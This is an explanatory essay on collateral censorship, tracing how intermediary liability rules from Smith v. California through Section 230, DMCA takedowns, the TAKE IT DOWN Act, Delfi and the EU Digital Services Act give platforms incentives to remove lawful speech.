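# Collateral censorship: intermediary liability, over-removal and liability for AI outputs

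## What collateral censorship is and why intermediaries remove too much

Collateral censorship occurs when a private party suppresses another person's speech for fear of being held liable for it. The term comes from American free speech law. Lawyers now use it mostly about the internet, where almost anything a person publishes depends on a company's willingness to carry it. Balkin (2009), in *The Future of Free Expression in a Digital Age*, explains that a threat of liability against A, who runs a network or online service, gives A a reason to control or block the speech of B, who uses it. This concern is a main argument for Section 230, the 1996 US statute that gives online services broad immunity from suits over what their users post.

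A is an intermediary, a party that carries, hosts or distributes other people's speech, such as a bookseller, a web host or a social media platform. B is the original speaker, who has an author's motives and knowledge. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. B therefore has no constitutional claim against a company that deletes B's post, and the debate is instead about the law that gave the company a reason to delete it.

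An employee might truthfully post on a message board about companies and their shares that her firm has falsified its accounts. The operator of the board has no way of knowing whether the post is true. If defamation law makes the operator liable for whatever users write, the operator will delete the post, because deleting it loses the operator almost nothing and keeping it might bring a lawsuit. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, uses a similar case and points out that true whistleblowing is among the most useful things anyone can post and also among the riskiest to host, which makes it one of the first things an operator would remove.

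Liability also deters authors, who may censor themselves by withholding lawful statements for fear of a suit. Wu argues that if this were the only problem, the remedy would be to change defamation law for everyone. Collateral censorship is a distinct problem, and a reason to treat intermediaries differently from authors, only because intermediaries suppress more than authors would have withheld.

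### From the bookseller to the web host

The US Supreme Court used this reasoning before the term existed. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller under such a rule would stock only books he had inspected, and that his burden "would become the public's burden". It called the result a censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". Wu finds two separate effects in the opinion. The first comes from volume, because a bookseller cannot read every book in the shop. The second is timidity, which would lead him to drop lawful books that merely looked dangerous, even if he had unlimited time to read them.

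The Court has accepted some losses of this kind. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974) it let the government convict a distributor who knew the general nature of the material, without proof that the distributor knew it was legally obscene. Cautious distributors will drop some lawful material under that rule. Wu reads the decision as a sign that the Court is much less concerned about collateral censorship when it regards the speech at the margin as filth, and suggests that some people might view discriminatory housing advertisements the same way.

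Meyerson's *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers* (1995) is the earliest work that either Balkin or Wu cites for the modern concept. In a passage that Wu quotes, Meyerson says that a distributor has no political conviction or pride of authorship to weigh against the cost of litigation, so even a small threat of litigation can make it stop carrying other people's speech.

Balkin's 1999 article *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* concerned the workplace, where harassment law can make an employer liable for what workers say to one another and so gives the employer a reason to restrict their speech. But an employer has a relationship with its staff, and Balkin's later restatement emphasizes ties of that sort. Holding one party liable for another's words can be sensible. The print edition of the *New York Times* is liable for what its reporters, columnists and even advertisers say in it,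 and book publishers are liable for their authors' words. These firms have a stake in the work and will defend it, while a company that carries strangers' messages has no such stake. Wu groups employers with newspapers and publishers because the law has traditionally treated each of them and its people as a single speaker, and has accepted the collateral censorship that results.

*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer 2006) examines the same problem from the government's side. Online speakers may be anonymous, abroad or too numerous to prosecute, so officials put pressure on whichever company in the chain of transmission is easiest to reach. This costs the government little because the company pays for the monitoring. In Pennsylvania, state officials tried to make internet providers block about 400 addresses that the officials associated with child pornography, and the providers also blocked around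 1.2 million innocent websites. In all but one instance, the providers complied without a court order. When one provider insisted on an order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused it of abetting paedophiles. The case is good evidence that providers give in easily, but weaker evidence of how they treat doubtful content, since much of the damage came from imprecise blocking methods. Blocking a group of sites is often easier than blocking a single page.

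Officials can also pressure companies without any liability rule. As Lakier (2026) recounts, the Supreme Court condemned a system of informal censorship in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* sixty years ago. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not intentionally use threats of regulatory sanctions to make companies cut ties with advocacy groups the officials dislike. Companies give in to such threats for much the same reason they give in to the threat of liability. But those cases depend on an official who wants to silence a particular speaker, while collateral censorship can result from an ordinary defamation rule written with no speaker in mind.

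### Why the host gives way before the author

A post is usually worth more to its author than to the company that hosts it. Wu lists several reasons people write product reviews without pay: to build a reputation, even a pseudonymous one; to take revenge on a seller who cheated them; to repay a site that once helped them; or just to have their say. The host gets none of these benefits. It earns advertising revenue, but that depends on the total flow of material and barely changes when one post disappears. Auction sites are a partial exception, since they lose a noticeable amount with each blocked listing, but even there the seller usually has more at stake than the site does.

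The author also knows more than the operator. An employee who reports falsified accounts may have seen the ledgers, and she can take a month to gather documents before she posts. The operator has only the text, many others like it, and little time, because holding every post until someone has checked it would itself stifle discussion. Wu adds that authors are prone to confirmation bias and may overrate the truth of what they write. This also makes them bolder than the operator, but there is little reason to protect boldness that comes from misjudgment.

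None of this would matter if the author and the host could bargain. The author could pay the host to keep the post up, or promise to cover any damages. Wu doubts that such deals can work at scale. Negotiating over each item costs more than the item is worth to the host. The value of a promise to cover damages depends on the host's chance of collecting, and an author willing to be sued for a cause may have no money.

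A common economic argument for protecting intermediaries rests on positive externalities, which are benefits to people who do not pay for them. Intermediaries capture only a small share of the social value of what passes through their systems, the argument goes, so they should not bear all of its costs. Wu objects that this is equally true of authors. A reader who avoids a crooked builder because of an online review pays the reviewer nothing, yet nobody proposes blanket immunity for reviewers. Positive externalities can justify treating intermediaries differently only if they are larger for intermediaries than for authors.

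Defamation law already makes some allowance for authors' fear of liability. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Wu argues that an allowance set for authors is too small for intermediaries, who care far less about the speech. This assumes that the law deters authors by about the right amount, which is disputable. The reasons Wu gives for pursuing intermediaries at all are that users hide behind pseudonyms, live outside the reach of American courts or cannot pay. Where those things are true, the law may deter authors too little, and some of the host's extra caution makes up the shortfall.

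### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much less legal risk a host can be willing to take than an author. Suppose each publishes a post only when their benefit from it is at least p times L, where p is the chance of liability and L is the damages, set here at 2,000. An author who values the post at 50 will accept a risk of up to 50/2,000, or 2.5%. A host that earns 0.01 from the same post will accept a risk of up to 0.01/2,000, or 0.0005%, which is one chance in 200,000.

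Suppose 1,000 posts each carry an independent 1% risk of being unlawful, and liability follows whenever a post is unlawful. The expected cost is 20 per post. Every author would publish, because a post is worth 50 to its author, but the host would remove every post, because it earns only 0.01 from each. On average, 10 of the removed posts are unlawful and about 990 are lawful. Even perfect sorting would earn the host less than a cent per post, so any check that costs a cent or more is not worth making. The whole board brings in only 10 against an expected liability of 20,000, so the host would do better to close it. Balkin similarly predicts that a blogger who was liable for readers' comments would not allow comments.

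Defence costs lead to more over-removal, because a defendant may have to pay them even when the claim is hopeless. If q is the chance of a suit and D the cost of answering it, the condition becomes b ≥ pL + qD. Take a post that is certainly lawful, so that p is zero, and let D be 500. The author will accept a 10% chance of a baseless suit, but the host will accept only one chance in 50,000. Above that level, the host removes the post even though it knows the post is lawful, so better lawyers or software for telling lawful from unlawful posts would not change its decision. Kreimer adds that a risk-averse intermediary that cannot estimate the danger may drop a customer as a kind of insurance, even where the expected loss is no greater than the expected gain.

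Whether all this removal is bad for society depends on the harm to victims, which does not affect the host's decision. If each unlawful post does 2,000 of harm, the total harm is 20,000, less than the authors' benefits of 50,000, so removal is a net loss even before counting the value to readers. If each does more than 5,000 of harm, the total harm exceeds the authors' benefits, and removal is a net loss only if the value to readers makes up the difference. The example also gives every post the same 1% risk, as if nobody could tell lawful posts from unlawful ones. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute focuses on how well they can be told apart. It treats Wu's account as the best theory of Section 230 and would allow exceptions only where errors in distinguishing good content from bad can be reduced to an acceptable level.

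More elaborate models support the same conclusion. The Laboratorium (2023), a law blog, announced one that has only a few components and produces both collateral censorship and the trade-off between moderating too much and too little.

### Whether customers restrain over-removal

Defenders of intermediary liability have relied on the argument that a host that deletes good material should lose users to one that does not. This argument deserves more consideration than the example gives it, since the example assumes that the host loses only a cent per deletion. Kreimer grants that the argument has some force. A search engine that refused every query containing the word "sex" would lose customers, but one that quietly left out a third of the relevant sites might not, because few people would notice.

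Customers can punish an intermediary only for removals they can see, so one that wants to avoid both lawsuits and complaints will remove things without telling anyone. Customers who do notice may find it hard to leave. When Kreimer wrote, many Americans went online through an employer, a college or a library that they had not chosen as a provider. Mobile phones have made that point less relevant, but his other point still applies: leaving a service means giving up an e-mail address or familiar tools, and people choose services as bundles in which freedom from censorship is only one item. If the blocking happens a layer or two upstream, the customer must first discover it and then persuade her own provider to complain. Wu agrees that market pressure might reduce the problem but thinks it unlikely to eliminate it.

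In a cleverer version of the objection, which Kreimer attributes to Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, the host would charge more to carry risky speech instead of removing it. In the calculation above, the author would pay 20 to keep up a post worth 50, and the effect would be the same as if the law had fined her directly.

Kreimer gives several reasons why charging users for liability risk would not prevent over-removal. Many services charge neither readers nor authors and have no way to bill for risk. A service that did bill would have to base its prices on average risk, so careful dissidents would pay for the recklessness of others, and the price would rise as careful customers left. Authors would also remain liable themselves. Someone who values a post at 30 and expects 20 in liability would publish it, but not if she also had to pay the host 20. If the host faces prison, no plausible payment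 would be enough.

These answers show that the market does little to protect a single unpopular item, though they don't measure how much lawful speech disappears. Some scholars accept the loss anyway. Wu cites Susan Freiwald's view that a rule requiring intermediaries to take down defamation can be worth having even if it has drawbacks, and concedes that the theory of collateral censorship provides no way to weigh lost criticism of companies against the injuries of people defamed online.

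### Where the argument does not apply

Wu argues that the theory can identify cases where immunity is unwarranted. The problem arises from applying one law to parties with different incentives, so it does not arise when the intermediary's incentives match the author's or when the law was never meant for authors.

A blogger who receives a rumour by e-mail and posts it has the incentives of an author, even though someone else invented it. Wu's main example is Ilena Rosenthal, a campaigner who posted to two internet newsgroups an e-mail attacking one of her opponents. The California Supreme Court held her immune under Section 230 because another person had written the words. Wu thinks this was a mistake, because Rosenthal was pursuing her own cause, did not have a large volume of messages to review, and had time to telephone a witness to check the story. If liability made her more careful, she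 would be censoring herself, and anyone who objects to that should want to change defamation law for all speakers.

Tom Cremers moderated a mailing list on museum security and sent out a reader's e-mail claiming that a woman owned looted paintings. Wu counts him as an intermediary because he was handling a stream of other people's messages under time pressure, and his standing as moderator did not depend on any one of them. The test is the social setting, including whether an audience would take the person to be speaking or merely relaying. Wu admits that the line is fuzzy. It is even harder to draw when a company's AI system composes the text and there may be no other author to point to.

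The other exception covers duties that make sense only for the intermediary. Suppose an internet provider promises to scan a customer's e-mail for viruses but fails to do it, and a virus wrecks her computer. The stranger who sent the virus made no such promise, so there is no original speaker whose caution can be compared with the provider's. Wu treats *Doe v. MySpace* (2008) similarly. A thirteen-year-old girl joined the social network by claiming to be eighteen, and a man who found her profile later assaulted her. Her family sued the company for having no system to check ages, and a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim. Wu replies that the family sued MySpace for believing the girl's statement, not for publishing it.

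A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, praises Wu's reading but questions whether Wu answered the best arguments for immunity in a related dispute over a flatmate-matching site that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation. The exception also doesn't guarantee that a duty to check ages would survive in court. Such a duty could still lead a company to shut out people entitled to use its service, and a court might strike it down for that reason. On Wu's view, the court would have to examine that particular duty on its merits and could not reject it simply because the company was an intermediary.

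## How strict liability, notice rules and immunity change what is removed

Before the internet, American defamation law sorted those who carry other people's words into three groups. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for everything it prints, including advertisements that nobody on its staff has read, though the plaintiff must often also prove some fault. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that an item is defamatory. A conduit, such as a telephone company, is not liable even if it knows what its customers are saying.

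A publisher has reason to read everything and leave out what it cannot check. Its position is close to strict liability, which applies regardless of knowledge or fault. The Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability on booksellers in *Smith v. California*. A distributor can wait until someone complains about an item, and then has reason to drop it. It also has some reason not to inspect items closely, because it may learn of unlawful content that way. A conduit has no legal reason to check or remove anything.

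Courts never fully worked out when a distributor is liable for defamation. If a bookshop must know that a statement is false, and not merely that the book contains it, then its liability is almost as slight as a telephone company's. Wu found few defamation cases against distributors, and judges had dismissed most of them. Perhaps most shops gave in to complaints, but even then there should be more reported cases against shops that refused. One of the few is a 1986 case in a Wyoming federal court, against a distributor that kept selling *Hustler* magazine after a complaint. Wu argues that plaintiffs preferred to sue the publisher, which controlled the text at its source and could pay damages. Decades of notice-based liability for bookshops are therefore a poor guide to how a web host would behave, since the author of a web post often has no publisher for plaintiffs to sue.

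### The penalty for moderating

The first American courts to consider online services disagreed about whether to treat them as distributors or publishers of the material they carried. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe, an early subscription network, as a distributor of the material in its forums. CompuServe escaped liability because there was no evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements at issue. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated a rival network, Prodigy, as a publisher, liable even for messages it did not know about. The court reasoned that Prodigy had told the public that it controlled what appeared on its bulletin boards, and that it enforced that control with screening software and with guidelines that volunteer board leaders applied.

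Together, the two decisions gave online services a reason to stop moderating. A service that deleted obscenities from its boards risked liability for every libel it missed, while one that deleted nothing kept the distributor's protection. Wu points out that a bookshop advertising family-friendly books would hardly have become the publisher of all of them. But a bookshop cannot cut a paragraph out of a newspaper, whereas an online service can remove a single message or filter particular words. This finer control made it easier for the court to hold Prodigy responsible.

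Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. Its key sentence bars courts from treating an online service, or anyone who uses one, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. The statute does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. It began as an amendment that Representatives Cox and Wyden offered as an alternative to a Senate plan to criminalise sending indecent material to minors. Cox told the House that it would reverse *Stratton Oakmont*. Most of the other members who spoke praised it for leaving the protection of children to parents, and none of them discussed how much liability online services should bear in general.

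So Congress mainly wanted to remove the penalty for filtering. Section 230's sponsors wanted services to feel free to remove more, though lawyers now defend it chiefly as a protection against excessive removal. Wu observes that the original aim explains why a service's liability should not depend on whether it moderates, but not why Congress should not have made every service liable for everything. Explaining that requires the argument from collateral censorship, which the courts supplied.

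### *Zeran* and the power to complain

In 1995 an unknown person posted messages on America Online that advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received abusive calls and asked the company to take the messages down. He sued over its slow response, arguing that Section 230 protected America Online only from liability as a publisher, and that it could still be liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts.

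A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It reasoned that a distributor counts as a kind of publisher in defamation law, so the statute's wording covers both. It also said that a service that became liable once notified would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they were defamatory, and that anyone who disliked a post could exploit this by complaining. Other courts followed, and Wu found none that ruled that a service lost its immunity once notified, apart from a brief departure in California that the state's supreme court ended in 2006.

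In the earlier example of a message board with 1,000 posts, 10 of them unlawful, strict liability led the host to remove all 1,000, including 990 lawful ones. Suppose that under a notice rule people complain about the 10 unlawful posts and 40 lawful ones. The host earns a cent from each post, too little to pay anyone to read the complaint, so it removes all 50. The number of lawful posts lost falls from 990 to 40. Under immunity the host has no legal reason to remove any post, so the 10 unlawful ones stay up unless it has its own reasons to remove them.

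On these invented figures, a notice rule does far less damage than strict liability. But the 40 lawful posts it removes are the ones somebody wanted gone. They are likely to include the employee's true report that her firm has falsified its accounts, while a dull post with the same legal risk stays up because nobody objects to it. The result also depends heavily on how many people send false complaints, which take little effort to write.

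### Notice and takedown in copyright law

Because Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, the United States has run a notice system for copyright alongside its immunity for defamation. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online services a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for users' infringements if they meet certain conditions. *Jawboning in Plain Sight* (Gellis, 2024), a paper for the R Street think tank that calls for the law to change, explains that the statute does not require a host to search for infringing material. A copyright owner, or someone claiming to be one, sends a notice identifying the material, and the host must remove it promptly to keep its protection.

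The user can reply with a counter-notice, and the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Gellis reports that users rarely send counter-notices, because doing so reveals their identity to the complainant and invites a lawsuit. A critic who posted a video anonymously must give up that anonymity to have it restored.

At each step the host does best by removing the material. If it wrongly rejects a notice, it may lose the safe harbour and face an expensive suit. If it removes lawful material in good faith, the statute shields it from a claim by the user. The host is also badly placed to judge a doubtful notice, because it would need to know who owns the work, what licences exist and whether the use is fair use, which American law permits for purposes such as criticism. Copyright owners are supposed to consider fair use before complaining, but Gellis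 says not all of them do so adequately. Some complainants do not own the work. In *BMG v. Cox*, a suit against the internet provider Cox Communications, the trial court threw out all the claims of one plaintiff that had earlier sent takedown notices, because that plaintiff had no right to enforce the copyrights.

That suit also concerned account termination, a harsher remedy than taking down a file. To keep the safe harbour, a service must have a policy for terminating repeat infringers' accounts, and courts had begun to treat repeated accusations as enough to require termination. Cutting off a household's internet connection stops its lawful speech online as well as the infringing downloads.

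In 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter made an early attempt to measure the quality of complaints. Wu reports that more than 30% of the copyright notices they studied raised substantive legal questions about the underlying claim. This supports the view that a host that obeys every notice will remove a good deal of lawful material. The figure is not a rate of over-removal, because a claim that raises a legal question may still succeed, and because the figure covers the notices sent, not how hosts responded.

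Mulligan (2013), in *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press*, argues that rules which encourage collateral censorship act as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before any court has found it unlawful. On this view, copyright law may violate the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press when it leads services to suppress material that infringes nothing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected and to license it or go to court within a short, fixed time. Section 512 reverses this order, because the material comes down first and the user must object before the complainant has to decide whether to sue. But a takedown notice affects only one host, and the user may post the same material elsewhere, whereas a Maryland cinema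 owner could not lawfully show an unapproved film anywhere in the state.

The threat behind these notices weakened on 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the takedown rules anyway, because the safe harbour is still worth having as an extra layer of protection.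 That forecast fits the incentive analysis, since even a much smaller legal risk can outweigh the little that a host gains from one user's video.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

In 2025, the U.S. Congress adopted a notice rule for intimate images published without the consent of the people depicted, including realistic fakes made with AI. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes publishing these images a crime in certain circumstances. It also lets the person depicted send a platform that hosts user content a signed removal request that identifies the image, gives contact details and briefly states a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual. Within 48 hours of a valid request, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

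The removal duty covers more images than the crime does. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the picture is not a matter of public concern, that the person depicted did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. The removal provision has none of these conditions. Someone who posts an intimate picture at the centre of a political scandal might therefore commit no crime, but the platform might still have to remove the picture.

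A platform that wrongly keeps an image faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act. A platform that removes an image in good faith, because the circumstances made its publication appear unlawful, is not liable even if the image proves lawful. If an image earns the platform one cent, the platform will keep it up only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is below about one in 5.3 million. The Act softens this a little by punishing only a failure to comply "reasonably" with a valid request. For example, a platform that takes the time to look can safely refuse a complaint about a photograph of a fully dressed politician, because the complaint is not valid.

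Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) object that the person who posted an image has no way to challenge its removal. Copyright law lets the poster file a counter-notice. The report also lists questions that courts may have to settle, including whether the removal duty covers AI fakes, which the Act names separately in its criminal provisions, and whether a platform could still use Section 230 as a defense against the FTC.

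There are reasons to accept more over-removal of intimate images than of allegedly defamatory posts. A victim can answer a false allegation but cannot undo the exposure of an intimate picture, and people can keep copying the picture while it is online. Most of these images also contribute little to public debate. A platform can usually tell whether a picture is intimate by looking at it, whereas checking an allegation may require investigating a company's accounts. Consent is harder to judge, because the image does not show it and a malicious complainant can falsely deny it.

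The FTC (2026) began enforcing the Act on 19 May 2026, after reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit, of their duties. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It appears to have brought no lawsuit under the Act by then. Platforms have therefore had to guess how strictly the agency will read "reasonably", and a cautious platform will assume a strict reading.

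### Europe's stricter approach

European law never adopted an immunity as broad as Section 230, and in *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a news site could be liable for readers' comments even before anyone complained about them. Delfi, one of Estonia's largest news sites, had published an article about a ferry company that readers blamed for destroying ice roads to the islands. About 20 of the 185 comments threatened or insulted the company's main shareholder. Delfi removed them on the day his lawyers complained, about six weeks after they appeared. The Estonian courts still held Delfi liable and awarded him the equivalent of 320 euros.

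The Grand Chamber found, by 15 votes to 2, no violation of Delfi's freedom of expression. The majority stressed that the comments were hate speech and incitement to violence, and that no legal analysis was needed to see they were unlawful. Delfi was a professional, commercial site that had invited comments on its own articles, and only Delfi could edit or delete comments once they were posted. Its word filter had missed obvious threats, the victim could not easily trace the commenters, and the damages award was small. The majority also said its ruling did not concern discussion forums or social media where the operator supplies no content of its own.

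Judges Sajó and Tsotsoria dissented, relying expressly on collateral censorship. They argued that a site that can be liable before anyone complains must either check every comment around the clock or close its comment section. The majority's answer works for the threats in the case, since removing them suppresses little lawful speech, but it is less convincing as a rule for future cases. A site cannot find the 20 unlawful comments without reading or filtering all 185, and any filter strict enough to catch every threat will also catch some angry but lawful comments.

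Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in 2018, gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful posts and generally a week to remove less obvious ones. It reserved fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures, so wrongly keeping a single post was much less risky for a network than under an ordinary notice rule. The law's effect on lawful speech is hard to isolate because networks also delete lawful posts under their own rules and would have removed some of them anyway. To estimate that effect, a researcher would need to know what the same network removed under the same rules in a place without the law.

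### Whether victims should bear the cost of immunity

Immunity leaves someone like Zeran with no claim against the company best able to stop the harm. America Online could have deleted the posts, and he could not sue their author because nobody knew who it was. Judges have sometimes applied the statute reluctantly. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court protected America Online from a suit over a gossip column it carried, but said it would have sided with the plaintiffs if it had been "writing on a clean slate".

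Danielle Citron, a law professor who studies online abuse, argues that even a well-balanced policy will sometimes deter too much and sometimes too little. How many errors of each kind to accept depends on how one weighs the conduct against the harm. Susan Freiwald uses similar reasoning to defend a duty to remove known defamation. Both are right that over-removal does not by itself refute a liability rule. Every law against libel deters some true statements, yet few people conclude that libel should be lawful. Their argument is strongest for posts like the fake advertisements, where the company could have seen from a quick look that the complaint was probably sound.

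Defenders of immunity reply that a rule cannot help only people with sound complaints. A notice rule that helps Zeran also helps a fraudulent company silence the employee who exposed it, and the host has little reason to find out whether a complaint is sound. Victims also keep their claim against the author. Wu notes that intermediaries' records can often identify a user who has not taken steps to hide. But the claim is little help against an author who did hide, or who is abroad or penniless.

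Other proposals fall between full immunity and liability on notice. Matthew Schruers argues for immunity on condition that a service monitors in good faith, and reads Section 230 as already providing something similar. Anthony Ciolli would shift legal fees between the parties and create a no-fault claim for defamation. Fee-shifting could give a host less reason to delete a post it knows to be lawful, because the host would recover its costs after defeating a hopeless suit. It would not help with a post that might be unlawful, because the host would still earn little by keeping the post and would risk damages.

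The law could instead make the host liable only if it ignores a court's finding that a post is defamatory. Very little lawful speech would disappear under that rule, because a judge would have looked at the evidence before the host had to act. But the victim would have to pay legal fees and wait for a ruling. A wait of several months may be tolerable for a false business review, but a ruling would have come far too late for Zeran, whose telephone was ringing every few minutes.

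## Duties on platforms to reduce systemic risk

A systemic-risk duty requires a platform to assess and reduce the risks that its service as a whole creates. Under the rules described so far, a platform's legal risk comes from particular items. In Zeran, for example, the court had to decide whether America Online was liable for specific posts that carried Zeran's telephone number. A platform can comply with a systemic-risk duty even if it fails to remove some unlawful posts, and hosting none does not guarantee compliance.

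The main example is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022. Under the Act, a host still loses its protection from liability for an individual item if it knows of illegal content and does not remove it promptly. But a complaint counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination" (Council of the EU, 2022). A firm's complaint about the employee who reported its falsified accounts would often fail that test, because nobody can tell from her post whether it is true. The Act's systemic-risk duties are additional and apply only to the largest services.

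### Assessment, mitigation, audit and fines

The extra duties cover platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates and supervises these services. By November 2026 its list included YouTube, TikTok, X, Wikipedia, several online shops and ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine.

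Article 34 requires each service to assess its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover the spread of illegal content and any negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. It must also cover negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, and those relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must examine how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contribute to each of these risks.

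Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The Act suggests many, including redesigning the interface, changing the recommendation system, labelling realistic fakes, checking users' ages and removing some kinds of illegal content faster. Article 37 requires the company to pay an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has complied. If the auditor is not fully satisfied, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing them.

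The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. A company can also end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the Commission finds a breach of the systemic-risk duties, the company must submit an action plan, and the Commission decides whether the plan is good enough.

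The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 follows a similar pattern. Ofcom enforces it and can fine platforms up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government dropped a planned duty on material that is "legal but harmful" to adults after critics objected that it would lead platforms to delete lawful speech. Platforms must still protect children from some lawful material, such as posts that encourage eating disorders. They must also treat a post as illegal once they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, so platforms will have to remove some posts even though a court would not convict the people who wrote them.

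### How a systemic duty can lead to over-removal

The European Act covers lawful speech more openly. Its preamble directs platforms to consider "information which is not illegal" but contributes to the listed risks, and mentions disinformation in particular. Most false statements about vaccines or elections are lawful in most of Europe. The Act also does not define "civic discourse", so a platform could regard a bitter campaign against immigration as part of that discourse or as a threat to it.

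Suppose a stricter filter for posts about elections would remove 9,000 more posts, 7,800 of them lawful, and would cut a company's chance of a 100 million euro fine by one percentage point. The lower risk is worth 1 million euros to the company, while the posts, at a cent each, are worth 90 euros. The company therefore gains from using the filter, even though no single post endangers it as one would under a notice rule. It might reduce the risk equally well by slowing the spread of all posts, which would remove nothing. But if that cost 5 million euros in advertising revenue, the company would choose the filter.

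The example assumes that nobody fines the company for removing the 7,800 lawful posts, which is the critics' main worry about enforcement. Newspapers and politicians notice when a false rumour spreads before an election, but hardly anyone notices a few thousand missing posts.

Balkin's 2014 account of "new-school" speech regulation places such duties in a wider pattern. Governments traditionally punished speakers and publishers directly. Now they also regulate speech through those who run its infrastructure, including search engines, payment systems and advertisers. They may threaten these intermediaries with liability, offer them immunity in return for cooperation, or influence them informally. Companies that want to avoid legal uncertainty often have reason to help even without threats.

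The Digital Services Act creates many occasions for this kind of influence because the Commission and the companies deal with each other continually. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, published a letter reminding Musk, X's owner, of the platform's duties concerning the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. Musk went ahead with the interview, but a company less willing to fight in public might have been more careful.

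*Against Privatized Censorship* (Land, 2020), which predates the Act, applies the collateral censorship argument to the delegation of such decisions to platforms. It argues that platforms will censor too much if a state gives them open-ended authority over other people's speech. Land would require specific definitions of harmful speech, graduated liability and some form of quasi-judicial oversight, but does not conclude that all delegation is unlawful.

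In *The Digital Services Act and Its Impact on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2021), the legal scholar Joan Barata objected that the risk provisions in the European Commission's draft extended to lawful content in very general terms, leaving platforms and regulators to decide what to restrict. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, is more concerned about the audits. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), Keller describes moderation becoming a compliance function, with standardised procedures that outsiders can check. A company can document a crude rule more easily than a careful judgment about irony or context.

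In *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), the majority staff of the US House Judiciary Committee argued that the Act leads to censorship of Americans, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. They cited a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The phrase accompanied a picture of a woman in a hijab with a caption calling her a terrorist. The exercise is therefore poor evidence that the Commission considers the phrase unlawful on its own, though it shows how officials' examples can signal what they expect.

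### Whether the Act's safeguards are enough

Wu's theory offers a reply to these critics because it makes an exception for duties that make sense only for an intermediary. The employee who writes about her firm's accounts has no recommendation system to test or complaints desk to staff. The Act also lets platforms reduce many risks without deleting anything, for example by switching off autoplay for children.

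The Act also protects speakers. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. A platform that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the user reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. After that, the user can go to a certified outside body. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if it loses. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, which makes it harder to silence a critic by complaining. Because freedom of expression is among the rights in Article 34, platforms must also assess the risk of large-scale over-removal.

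These protections go well beyond what American copyright law gives a user, and they meet several of Land's conditions. They offer less protection against the election filter in the example, because the ban on general monitoring limits what governments may impose, and the company would be adopting the filter by choice. The duty to give reasons applies only when a platform restricts a post as illegal or as a breach of its terms. If a platform adjusts its ranking so that every video about depression reaches fewer people, it appears to owe their makers no explanation. Losing viewers is better than being deleted but harder to notice, so Kreimer's point that customers can punish only the removals they see applies with more force.

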